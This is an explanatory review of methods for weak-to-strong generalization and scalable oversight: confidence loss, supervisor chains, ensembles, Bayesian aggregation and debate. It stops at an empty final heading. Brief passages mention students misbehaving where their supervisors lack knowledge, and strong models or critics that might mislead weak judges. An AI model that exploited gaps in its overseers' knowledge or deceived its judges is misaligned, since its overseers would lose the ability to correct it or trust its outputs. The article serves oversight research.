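# Methods proposed to keep weak-to-strong generalization working at large capability gaps

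## What is weak-to-strong generalization, and what happens to it as the capability gap widens?

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a machine learning model is trained on labels from a less capable model and becomes more accurate than the model that supplied them. Researchers at OpenAI described it in large language models in 2023. AI safety researchers study it as a small-scale stand-in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves, which they expect to grow.

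Developers now train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's outputs and training reinforces the behavior they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good behavior from bad. But a rater may have no reliable way to tell whether a million lines of intricate code do what the user asked or are safe to run, so some of the ratings will be wrong. The model might then learn the task the rater had in mind, or it might learn to give whatever answer the rater would give, including the mistakes. This is hard to test with real people because, on tasks where they cannot judge the answers, nobody has correct answers to score the model against.

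### Supervisor, student and ceiling

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) avoided the difficulty by using a small language model in place of the human. The small model struggles with tasks that people can already grade, so the researchers have the correct answers and can measure how well a larger model performs without them.

Researchers first finetune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on correct labels for some task, and use its predictions on new examples as weak labels. They then finetune a much larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the weak labels alone. Finally, they finetune another copy of the large model on correct labels. That copy's score, the strong ceiling, estimates what the large model can do with perfect supervision. The hope is that the large model has already learned most of what the task needs in pretraining, so the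 weak labels only have to elicit this knowledge, not teach it.

The measure of success is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the PGR is 10/20, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor gets 0, and one that reaches the ceiling gets 1.

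PGR needs careful interpretation because it divides the student's gain over its supervisor by the gap between supervisor and ceiling. With a supervisor at 78% and a ceiling at 80%, a student at 79% has recovered half the gap, but on a test of 1,000 questions that gain is only ten answers, which could be due to chance. PGR can also fall while the gain rises. In an image-recognition experiment by Burns and colleagues, AlexNet, an older network with 56.6% accuracy, supervised two stronger models. One reached 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, a PGR of 0.58. The other reached 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%, a PGR of 0.42, even though it gained nearly twice as many points. A lower PGR at a wider gap may only mean that the ceiling is higher.

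*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) argues that the ceiling is set too low, because a weak supervisor sometimes has knowledge the strong model lacks, and a student that combined the knowledge of both could exceed it.

### The 2023 results

Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute varied by a factor of about ten million. They tried three kinds of task: 22 language datasets converted to two-way classification; chess puzzles, where the model must find the best move; and reward modeling, where it predicts which of two chatbot replies human raters preferred. Reward modeling is the closest of the three to what developers do, because it is part of RLHF.

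Students trained by naive finetuning, meaning training on the weak labels with no further technique, outperformed their supervisors in almost every setting. The effect of a wider compute gap depended on the task. On the language datasets, PGR stayed above 20% even at the widest gaps. For a given supervisor, it rose as the student grew, and it often exceeded 50% for the largest students. On chess, PGR could exceed 40% when supervisor and student were close in compute, but it fell as the student grew and was near zero with the weakest supervisors. Some large students finetuned on very weak chess labels did worse than the same models without finetuning. On reward modeling, PGR was usually around 10% and almost never above 20%, even at fairly small gaps.

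The common summary that weak-to-strong generalization fades as the capability gap widens is right for chess but wrong for the language tasks. On reward modeling, there was little generalization to begin with.

### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

Naive finetuning trains the student to reproduce the weak labels, including their errors. A student that did this perfectly would have a PGR of zero. EleutherAI, a research group that replicated the work, notes that weak-to-strong generalization depends on the student not being too good at its training objective.

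Burns and colleagues trained students on a weak supervisor's labels for reward modeling and tracked their accuracy against the correct labels. Accuracy mostly kept climbing when the capability gap was small, but at large gaps it often rose and then fell, well before the student had gone through the data once. The student was learning to reproduce the supervisor's errors, which differs from ordinary overfitting because it had not yet seen any example twice. Stopping training at the best moment would have added about 5 percentage points of performance gap recovered (PGR) on reward modeling and 15 on the language tasks, but finding that moment requires the correct labels, which a real overseer would not have.

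Students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some mistakes, but larger students copied fewer than smaller ones did. Burns and colleagues suspect that a large pretrained model has trouble fitting a small model's errors from limited data. They tested this in a simplified setting with linear classifiers on a model's internal features. When the student could by construction reproduce everything the supervisor did, it barely improved on the supervisor. When random flips replaced the supervisor's errors at the same overall accuracy, the student was far more accurate than its labels, so the kind of error matters as well as the error rate.

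### The confidence loss

If imitation is the trouble, one remedy is to let the student disagree. Burns and colleagues add a term to the training objective that rewards the student for trusting its own predictions:

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\,\text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat f_t(x)\big)$$

CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a mismatch between predicted probabilities and a target. The student's prediction on example $x$ is $f(x)$, and the weak label is $f_w(x)$. $\hat f_t(x)$ is the student's own prediction rounded to 1 if $f(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$, and to 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ on this rounded prediction starts at zero, so the student at first trains only on the weak labels. Over the first fifth of training, $\alpha$ rises to 0.5, or to 0.75 for the largest students, and then stays fixed.

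At the widest compute gap, with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than naive finetuning. The method adjusts its threshold so that half of each batch falls in each class. This assumes that the trainer knows how common each answer is, which is only practical for tasks with a few possible answers.

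Two later tests are less encouraging, but both used much narrower gaps. EleutherAI used a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and an 8-billion-parameter student. PGR was positive on all 21 datasets that could show a difference, and the confidence loss beat plain cross-entropy on 16 of them, but its average advantage was not statistically significant (p = 0.135). EleutherAI notes that Burns and colleagues' curves also show little benefit at this model size, so the null result doesn't contradict the large-gap finding, which remains unreplicated.

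*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) ran the other test, on open-ended chat, using a 3-billion-parameter model to supervise a 7-billion-parameter one from the same Qwen2.5 family. The larger model had already been through instruction training. Training it on the smaller model's replies with the confidence loss lowered its average score on two instruction-following benchmarks from 35.2 to 25.3. A pair of Llama models showed a similar drop.

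### Two differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues name two ways in which their setup is easier than the real problem. The first is that their large models were probably less able to imitate their supervisor's errors. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so a future model will probably be very good at predicting what a person would say, including mistakes. The large models in the experiments had no comparable training in predicting a small model's answers. To test how much this could matter, the researchers made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's answer to every prompt. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002 under naive finetuning, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 under the confidence loss. The test removed nearly all of the reported gain, though it is an extreme case because a human overseer's answer won't be in the prompt.

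The other difference is that pretraining data already contains human-level answers. A question from a science dataset, or something close to it, has very likely appeared on the web, so the strong student may need only slight prompting to recall the answer. Knowledge beyond the human level would have no such written source and could be harder to draw out. The AlexNet experiment is some evidence against this worry, because its students had seen images without classification labels and still outperformed their supervisor. Later work confirms that weak-to-strong generalization depends heavily on pretraining. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested hundreds of checkpoints saved during the training of two families of open language models. Early checkpoints failed to outperform their supervisors, and the ability to do so emerged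 abruptly later in pretraining. It is unknown how this ability would carry over to skills that a model acquired some other way.

### Gap size in later work

The contrastive method does much better than the confidence loss on chat. It generates replies by favoring words to which the weak model assigns a higher probability after alignment training than before. This filters out some of the noise the two versions share. The strong student trains on these replies, then trains again to prefer them to its own. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the average score rose from 35.2 to 52.7.

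In one set of experiments, weak-to-strong generalization produced smaller gains when the size gap was wider. A 7-billion-parameter student improved less under a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor than under one of its own size. However, the larger supervisor was also better, and the comparison cannot separate that effect from the effect of the smaller gap. In the same experiments, a 7-billion-parameter student with a 3-billion-parameter supervisor gained more than a 3-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter supervisor, although the size ratios were roughly the same. The capability gap depends on both the supervisor's ability and the student's, and the two can have opposite effects.

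*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* finds that the more similar a student's mistakes are to its supervisor's, the less the student improves from weak-to-strong training (a correlation of −0.85). The correlation weakens to −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models. Average accuracy can also hide misbehavior. In *Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024), students misbehaved more on matters that they understood and their supervisors did not, and this worsened as the capability gap grew.

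In more recent experiments, the naive baseline still falls far short of the ceiling. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, Anthropic) paired a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor with a 4-billion-parameter student, chosen partly for the substantial performance gap between them. Most baselines recovered around 0.2 of that gap. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on chat preferences and recovered 0.23. A team of AI agents searching for new methods recovered 0.97 in five days, but one of their top methods then produced no significant gain on a production-scale Claude model.

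### What theory says about the limits

Several groups have tried to work out when a student can beat its supervisor at all. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a bound for classification tasks:

$$\big|\,d(\text{truth}, \text{student}) - d(\text{truth}, \text{supervisor})\,\big| \le C\sqrt{d(\text{supervisor}, \text{student})}$$

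Here $d$ is the average distance between two sets of predicted probabilities, and $C$ is a constant. The student's error can differ from the supervisor's only as far as the two models disagree, and naive finetuning minimizes that disagreement. The bound is symmetric, so it also allows the student to be worse than its supervisor by the same margin.

A student's disagreement with its supervisor is useful only when it comes from supervisor errors the student fails to absorb. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) studies this in linear models, where the student inherits the supervisor errors it can represent and filters out the rest. In two constructed cases, the supervisor has a mean squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. If language models behave the same way, a very capable student is at a disadvantage because it can represent almost all of its supervisor's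 errors. Random error is easier to remove. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows, also in a simplified model, that when a supervisor's error is mostly variance, a student can always achieve an error that shrinks faster with scale than the supervisor's. There is also some theoretical support for the confidence loss. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) finds that more decisive student predictions can promote weak-to-strong generalization.

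More weak labels do not necessarily help. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, identify conditions in linear regression under which the student outperforms its supervisor only with an intermediate number of weak labels, because too few provide too little signal and too many pass on the supervisor's noise. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find a similar pattern over training time in small neural networks with plentiful data, where the student corrects wrong labels early but further training can undo the gain. This matches the mid-training drop in reward modeling. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a study of language models trained to match another model's outputs, uses a formula in which the student's loss converges to its supervisor's as the student's size and training data grow without limit.

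## Do more supervisors help, in sequence or side by side?

If a wide capability gap hurts weak-to-strong generalization, extra models might help in two ways. Researchers can put intermediate models between the weak supervisor and the strong student, so that each step crosses a smaller gap. Or they can have several weak supervisors label the same data, in the hope that some will correctly label examples that others get wrong.

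### Passing labels up a chain

In bootstrapping, an old proposal in AI alignment, people would align a model slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to align a more capable one, and so on. Burns and colleagues tested a version of this on chess puzzles. The weak supervisor labeled puzzles for a somewhat larger model, which trained on those labels and then produced new labels for a larger model still. Each chain had two intermediate models, so it took three rounds of training to reach the final student.

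On chess, accuracy flattened with naive finetuning as the compute gap grew, but it kept rising with bootstrapping, which helped the largest students most. In preliminary experiments, bootstrapping produced small improvements on the language tasks and none on reward modeling.

An example with invented numbers shows why the task matters. Suppose the supervisor scores 40%, three students of increasing size have ceilings of 50%, 60% and 70%, and PGR is 10% over the whole jump but 50% over each small step, roughly as in chess. If the supervisor trains the largest student directly, that student recovers a tenth of the distance from 40% to 70% and reaches 43%. In the chain, the first student gets halfway from 40% to 50%, reaching 45%. The second gets halfway from 45% to 60%, reaching 52.5%, and the last gets halfway from 52.5% to 70%, reaching about 61%.

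If PGR is instead 50% over the whole jump but only 20% per step, the direct route gives 55%. The chain gives 42%, then 45.6%, then about 50%, so the intermediate models lower the final result. The language tasks were closer to this case, because PGR on them rose with the size of the student.

The reward modeling result is harder to explain. PGR was low at every gap, but by the same arithmetic a chain should still help a little. If PGR were 10% at every gap, the final student would reach 43% directly and nearly 46% through the chain, because its last supervisor is better than the original one. The arithmetic may fail because it accounts only for a supervisor's accuracy. An intermediate model has learned from weak labels, and the errors it picked up may be easy for the next model to copy.

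Some evidence on chains of supervisors comes from on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and trains to match the teacher's probabilities for them. In *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a 0.5-billion-parameter model learned a task by reinforcement learning, and larger models then learned from it either directly or through a chain of intermediate models. Every chain ended slightly lower than direct transfer. At 14 billion parameters, 28 times the size of the first teacher, the chain scored 76.8% and direct transfer 77.7%. The 3-billion-parameter student did worse when taught by the 1.5-billion-parameter intermediate model than by the original teacher, even though the intermediate model scored higher on the task (53.0% against 39.8%). Direct transfer already worked well here, so the result is compatible with the chess finding if chains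 help only where direct transfer fails.

Chains also pass on factual errors. In *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024) had small models answer questions in the style of a pirate, often wrongly. They wanted GPT-4o-mini to learn the style without the mistakes. Training GPT-3.5-Turbo first and using it as the supervisor gave some protection, but accuracy still suffered. On questions from a truthfulness benchmark, GPT-4o-mini's answers scored between 2.9 and 5.3 out of 10 for content, depending on the weak model. When it instead trained on fresh answers that a strong model wrote after seeing a few weak examples, the scores were all above 7.

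An intermediate model may also reduce misbehavior that isn't visible in average accuracy. In *Super(ficial)-alignment*, students learned harmlessness from a weak supervisor while also training for helpfulness, which partly conflicts with it. Adding this second goal made some of their previously correct harmlessness judgments wrong. The researchers measured the share of these new errors that fell within the student's knowledge but outside the supervisor's. With Mistral-7B as the final student, this share was consistently lower when an intermediate model was placed between supervisor and student, though still well above zero. The researchers attribute the reduction to the intermediate model having some of the knowledge that the original supervisor lacks. Each experiment was a single training run, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

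### Dividing the work among specialists

A vote among supervisors helps when most of them are right, but on a hard problem perhaps only one is right, and the others would outvote it. *Co-Supervised Learning* (Liu and Alahi, 2024) therefore uses specialists, each trained on one part of the task. Developers usually train a model on correct labels to assign each example to a specialist for labeling. A real overseer would not have those correct labels, so Liu and Alahi use the student's own predictions to assign the examples.

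The student first trains on labels from a single generalist. Each specialist then labels the data, and for every example the method picks the specialist whose label is closest to the student's current prediction. The student retrains on the chosen labels, and the process repeats with more specialists, each covering a narrower area. This can work because the student may correctly classify an image as a dog even when only the specialist can identify the breed.

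Two filters discard doubtful labels. For each specialist, the researchers train a separate copy of the student on that specialist's labels alone. They drop a label if this copy disagrees with either the specialist or the main student. The test for agreement is lenient, based on the top three classes, so each round removes only a small part of the data.

In the experiments, AlexNet supervised DINOv2, a much stronger image model. The researchers split the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard set of labeled photographs, among 2, 4 and then 8 specialists. When the right specialist was chosen for every image, each doubling added more than 5 points to the supervisors' collective accuracy. Choosing specialists by the student's predictions achieved about two thirds of this gain. With eight specialists and the filters, PGR was more than 15 points higher than with one generalist. On DomainNet, whose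 images come in six styles, such as sketches and paintings, six specialists raised PGR by 17 points when they supplied only the class and by 14 when they supplied probabilities.

The specialists may have improved the results only by making the supervisor more accurate, rather than by preserving generalization across a gap. Liu and Alahi had already found that PGR with a single AlexNet fell steadily as they made it less accurate. Specialists raise the accuracy of the labels, so some improvement was to be expected. Three doublings at two thirds of the ideal gain would make the labels about 10 points more accurate. If the generalist and the ceiling were 40 points apart, a 15-point rise in PGR would raise the student's accuracy by only 6 points, and better labels could account for all of that. A fair test would compare the specialists with a single supervisor of the same overall accuracy.

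Results for language models also suggest that much of the benefit comes from better labels. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) builds an ensemble by boosting, in which each new weak model trains mainly on what the previous ones got wrong. The ensemble writes its answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, combining the models' probabilities with more weight on the more accurate models. With 3-billion-parameter supervisors and a 7-billion-parameter student, accuracy on Quartz, a set of reasoning questions, rose from 81.3% to 85.2% for the supervisor and from 85.0% to 88.1% for the student.

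The student's lead over its supervisor therefore shrank from 3.7 points to 2.9. PGR measured against the ensemble still rose, from about 0.49 to 0.81, because the supervisor's distance to the ceiling shrank even more. Agrawal and colleagues report nine comparisons for these models, and in seven of them the supervisor gained more than the student. They also tested older models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters and found consistent improvements, except where the models were too small to learn anything meaningful. That exception matters because the smallest supervisors have the widest gaps.

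A better supervisor is still useful, and a panel of human experts might well provide one. But when nobody on the panel can answer a question, the student still has to generalize from wrong labels. Liu and Alahi tested only image recognition, and say it is unclear how their findings carry over to language or reward modeling.

### Learning a distribution over the labels

*Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) keeps every supervisor's label for every example. It treats the labels as a small sample from a wider distribution of opinion and trains the student to estimate that distribution.

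For each possible answer $k$, the student outputs a positive number $\alpha_k$, which works rather like a count of votes. Each answer's share of the total, $\alpha_0$, is its predicted probability, and the size of the total shows how firm the prediction is. Counts of 3 and 1 predict the first answer with 75% probability, and so do counts of 30 and 10, but the second prediction is firmer. The counts define what statisticians call a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. For a single label, the loss is:

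$$L = \sum_k y_k\,(\log \alpha_0 - \log \alpha_k) \;+\; \lambda\,\text{KL}\big(\text{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\text{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big)$$

Here $y_k$ is 1 for the labeled answer and 0 for the others. The first term rewards the student for making the labeled answer likely. The second is a regularizer, with weight $\lambda$, that penalizes votes for other answers. In $\tilde\alpha$ the count for the labeled answer is reset to 1, so only the votes for other answers are left, and KL measures how far these are from no evidence. The full method sums this loss over all the weak models, weighting each possible answer by the probability the weak model gave it. It can also include the confidence loss by treating the student's own prediction as another label.

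The first term does less than it appears to. The mean of the Dirichlet distribution gives answer $k$ the probability $\alpha_k/\alpha_0$, so

$$\sum_k y_k\,(\log \alpha_0 - \log \alpha_k) = -\sum_k y_k \log \frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0},$$

which is ordinary cross-entropy on that mean. Multiplying all the counts by ten leaves it unchanged, so it gives the student no information about how firm a prediction should be. Any advantage over simple averaging has to come from the regularizer, the confidence term or the two together.

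The experiments suggest that combining supervisors helps. Five weak models judged whether answers to science questions were correct. Each had about a billion parameters, and their accuracies ranged from 68.5% to 73.1%. The student had 7.7 billion parameters and a ceiling accuracy of 89.8%.

| Supervision | PGR without confidence loss | PGR with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Best single weak model | 0.603 | 0.714 |
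| Five models, simple averaging | 0.641 | 0.754 |
| Five models, Bayesian method | 0.627 | 0.828 |

The Bayesian method beat averaging in all three training runs when the confidence loss was used, but was no better without it. With the loss, its accuracy was 86.6%, against 85.3% for averaging, a difference of 13 questions in a test of 1,000. The Bayesian method may benefit more from the confidence loss because the regularizer keeps the student's predictions tentative where the supervisors disagree, so the loss is less likely to reinforce an early mistake. Cui and colleagues did not test this directly. On a second dataset, which tests commonsense reading comprehension, the method reached a PGR of 0.571 with three supervisors, compared with 0.399 for the best single supervisor.

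The evidence from text generation is weaker. The task was to pick out details such as times and names from commands to a home assistant. With five supervisors and the confidence loss, average PGR was 0.668, but the standard deviation across three runs was 0.166. Simple averaging without the confidence loss reached 0.606, a difference well within that variation. The 0.668 also depended on giving better supervisors more weight. With equal weights, PGR fell to 0.589. An overseer without correct answers might not know which supervisors to favor.

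Adding a supervisor can even hurt. In another method Cui and colleagues tried on this task, the weak models jointly choose one answer for the student to learn. Adding a fifth model that performed poorly on this task lowered PGR from 0.549 to 0.037.

All of these experiments used a gap of about sevenfold in parameters, so they don't show whether the method would hold up better than averaging as the gap widens.

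### When supervisors share their mistakes

Combining supervisors works best when they make different mistakes. If five supervisors are each right 71% of the time on yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right about 85% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the vote is still right only 71% of the time.

The five models in the science experiment fall between these extremes. Cui and colleagues report that any two of them agreed on about 75% of the test questions, and take this as a sign that the models complement each other. But two models with this accuracy would agree only about 59% of the time if their errors were independent. At 75% agreement, both are wrong on roughly 16% of the questions, about twice the rate expected from independent errors.

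Shared errors among supervisors may become a bigger problem as models improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* finds that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities increase. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also finds more similar errors among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Choosing supervisors from different families helps somewhat. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) used simple classifiers to read 15 open-weight models' judgments of the same claims from their internal activity. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families.

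Shared errors are also hard to detect, because supervisors who make the same mistake agree with one another. Li and Cai prove for linear models that disagreement among supervisors shows how their errors differ but not what the errors have in common. They construct two situations with different correct answers, in which each of two supervisors gives the same labels in both. The best student comes from giving the first supervisor five eighths of the weight in one situation and three eighths in the other. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two situations, but some correct labels can. The number of labels needed depends on how many supervisors the student must choose between, not on the size of the student's internal representation. This is encouraging for large capability gaps, provided an overseer can obtain any correct labels on tasks beyond their own ability.

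## Can debate make a weak supervisor good enough?

Debate draws on the strong model's knowledge and is meant to help with questions that none of the weak supervisors can answer, where combining them does little. Two copies of the strong model argue for opposing answers, and the weak supervisor reads the arguments before labeling the data, so that the student trains on better labels. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 on the premise that refuting a lie is easier than telling a convincing one. If that is true, a supervisor that could not find the flaw in an argument may still recognize it once the opponent points it out. The supervisor would have to trust answers it can't check if it used the simpler method of asking the strong model directly.

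### Training the supervisor on debates

In *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used Qwen-14B as both debater and strong student, and Qwen-7B as the weak supervisor. Each example is a two-way judgment, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is correct. One copy of Qwen-14B argues that the answer is correct. A second copy argues that it is wrong and lists flaws in the first argument, and then the first copy replies.

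The researchers add this transcript to the question and finetune Qwen-7B on the longer input with correct labels. They do this four times, generating new debates each time, because a small model may miss the useful parts of any one long argument. They then average the four models' predictions on new questions to get weak labels, and train a fresh copy of Qwen-14B on those labels.

The table gives accuracy in percent, with the student's PGR in brackets, also in percent.

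| Dataset | Weak supervisor | Naive finetuning | Confidence loss | Debate | Strong ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science questions) | 90.0 | 91.5 (44.1) | 91.4 (41.2) | 92.6 (76.5) | 93.4 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no reading questions) | 86.0 | 88.0 (51.3) | 88.2 (56.4) | 88.7 (69.2) | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA (commonsense reading) | 87.5 | 88.2 (30.4) | 87.9 (17.4) | 88.8 (56.5) | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH (preferences between chatbot replies) | 48.8 | 49.5 (35.0) | 49.5 (35.0) | 50.2 (70.0) | 50.8 |

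Debate did best on all four datasets, but the gaps between supervisor and ceiling are so small that PGR exaggerates its advantage. On SciQ, debate raised PGR by 32 points over naive finetuning but accuracy by only 1.1 points. On the other three datasets, it raised accuracy by 0.6 or 0.7 points.

The AnthropicHH result means very little. Guessing gives 50% on this task and the ceiling is 50.8%, so the large model learned almost nothing even from correct labels. A PGR of 70% corresponds to an accuracy of 50.2%. On a test of 10,000 questions, luck alone would typically shift a guesser's score by half a point.

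Better labels alone could explain the gain, as with the image-recognition specialists. Lang and colleagues measure PGR relative to a Qwen-7B supervisor that had no access to debates, and they don't report how accurate the four debate-trained models' labels were.

### How much of the gain comes from debate?

With one debate-trained supervisor, the student beat naive finetuning by 0.2 points on three datasets and matched it on AnthropicHH. Using four supervisors that shared the same transcripts and differed only in their training seed added at most another 0.2 points. Giving each supervisor its own debates added 0.4 to 0.8 points more. Most of the improvement therefore came from generating several debates about each question and averaging over them.

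Lang and colleagues also compared debate with two other kinds of help. In consultancy, one copy of the strong model argues for an answer chosen at random. In market-making, it argues for whichever answer the weak supervisor did not choose. Debate beat both on every dataset, by 0.5 to 1.1 points. However, debate had three turns and the others had one, and it is unclear from the paper whether the others also used four supervisors with different transcripts. A single debate-trained supervisor beat consultancy by only 0.1 to 0.4 points.

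The debates may have been poor. In Lang and colleagues' printed example, one debater claims that electromagnets are too weak to lift heavy objects. The other replies that electromagnets do lift magnetic materials, but doesn't address their strength. A supervisor who didn't already know the answer would learn little from this exchange. Debates longer than three turns lowered the student's accuracy, which the researchers attribute to Qwen-14B's trouble with long transcripts.

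The strong models in these experiments had only twice as many parameters as their weak supervisors and scored only 2 to 4 points higher in accuracy. Lang and colleagues excluded models from the older GPT-2 family as supervisors because they considered them too weak to work closely with a strong model. That may be sensible for testing the method, but it leaves out the large gaps where a supervisor most needs help.

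### A supervisor with no practice at judging

An earlier experiment with a weaker supervisor had worse results. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning*, Sang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used a 1.8-billion-parameter chat model, not trained on the task, to judge debates on SciQ and label the data. Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model argued for three rounds, and a student of the same size trained on the resulting labels.

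Without debate, the weak model's accuracy was 67.6% and the student's was 82.6%. After one round of debate, these fell to 64.2% and 81.9%. By the third round they had risen to 66.7% and 82.2%, still slightly below the results without debate. In one case, the small model alone correctly rejected "hydrogen" as the answer to a question about what organic chemistry studies, but accepted it after reading a debate in which one side argued that hydrogen is the most abundant element in living organisms.

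The strong model helped more when it wrote background information on each question than when it argued. The weak model's accuracy rose 7.3 points to 74.9%, and the student's rose 2.2 points to 84.8%. As in most of the ensemble experiments, the student gained less than its supervisor. This kind of help depends on the strong model being honest, since no opponent challenges what it writes.

Sang and colleagues suggest that the debates were too long and complex for such a small model, and that their debaters followed instructions poorly. Lang and colleagues used larger supervisors and trained them with correct labels to use debates. A human overseer could practice similarly on questions with known answers, but this would help only if arguments about harder questions have similar flaws.

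### When the judge is much weaker than the debaters

Most other research on debate measures how often the judge reaches the right verdict but does not train a student on the results. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro debate in front of judges of varying strength. When the debaters could read an article that the judge could not, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, which did no better than when it answered alone.

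On text questions where everyone had the same information, Gemma 7B did worse with debate, GPT-3.5 did slightly better, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is unfamiliar to models whose training favors answering questions directly, and they propose finetuning judges for the task. This explanation would fit the better results that Lang and colleagues got with trained supervisors.

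Results with newer models are more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the strong model proposes a solution, a second copy acts as critic, and a weaker judge decides whether the solution is correct. The critic may agree with the proposer, so neither copy has to defend an answer it would label false. The paper compares this setup with a form of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own solution and there is no critic. The judge is scored by macro-F1, which averages its performance on correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

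| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Change with debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7%, 65.2% | +7.3 or +14.0, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
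| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |

The gap in problem-solving ability does not explain where debate worked. Gemini 3 Flash solved one logic problem in eight on its own, yet it benefited from debates between models that could solve five in eight. According to Elasky and colleagues, for debate to work, the critic must be better than the judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them.

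The gpt-oss judge met neither condition. A review of its correct verdicts found that it had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The judges that benefited from debate did their own checking in at least 78% of cases in every format. Three pairings met both conditions and the other two met neither, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

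This suggests that a judge needs at least the ability to check a specific objection, such as an input that makes a program fail, which can be much easier than writing the program. But the three successful judges scored within 3 points of the critic, so an overseer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly and done about as well. A separate judge matters more if the critic might be trying to mislead, and this design doesn't test that.

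A less adversarial format may be easier for weak judges to follow. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models work through their disagreement step by step, and the judge reviews the consensus they reach. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, while two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The models could also agree on the same mistake, in which case neither would point it out to the judge.

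### Why people benefited and some models did not

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested both human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated claims about little-known developments in science and technology, and about half of the human judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while hearing from a single advocate made no significant difference (51.3% before and 48.8% after). However, the debate group had more room to improve because it started with lower accuracy, and it finished only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing.

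Results for the eight AI judges varied. When the researchers did not prompt the judges to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% before the debate to 90.4% after it, while that of the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of the others showed no significant change. The paper's title is too sweeping, because some AI judges did improve and GPT-5.2 was far more accurate than the human judges both before and after the debate.

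Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information. The human judges in the study knew little about the topics but could presumably follow an argument. Gemma-3-4B got many answers right before reading the debates and wrong afterward. Debate therefore seems better suited to a judge who knows less than the debaters than to one who reasons less well.

The task probably matters too. Elasky and colleagues' judges could test an objection against the code or puzzle in front of them, but a judge of claims about a topic such as the history of supersonic aircraft can often only weigh one assertion against another. People may face the same difficulty with many of the questions on which they would need help supervising AI.

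### Training the strong model on a judge's verdicts

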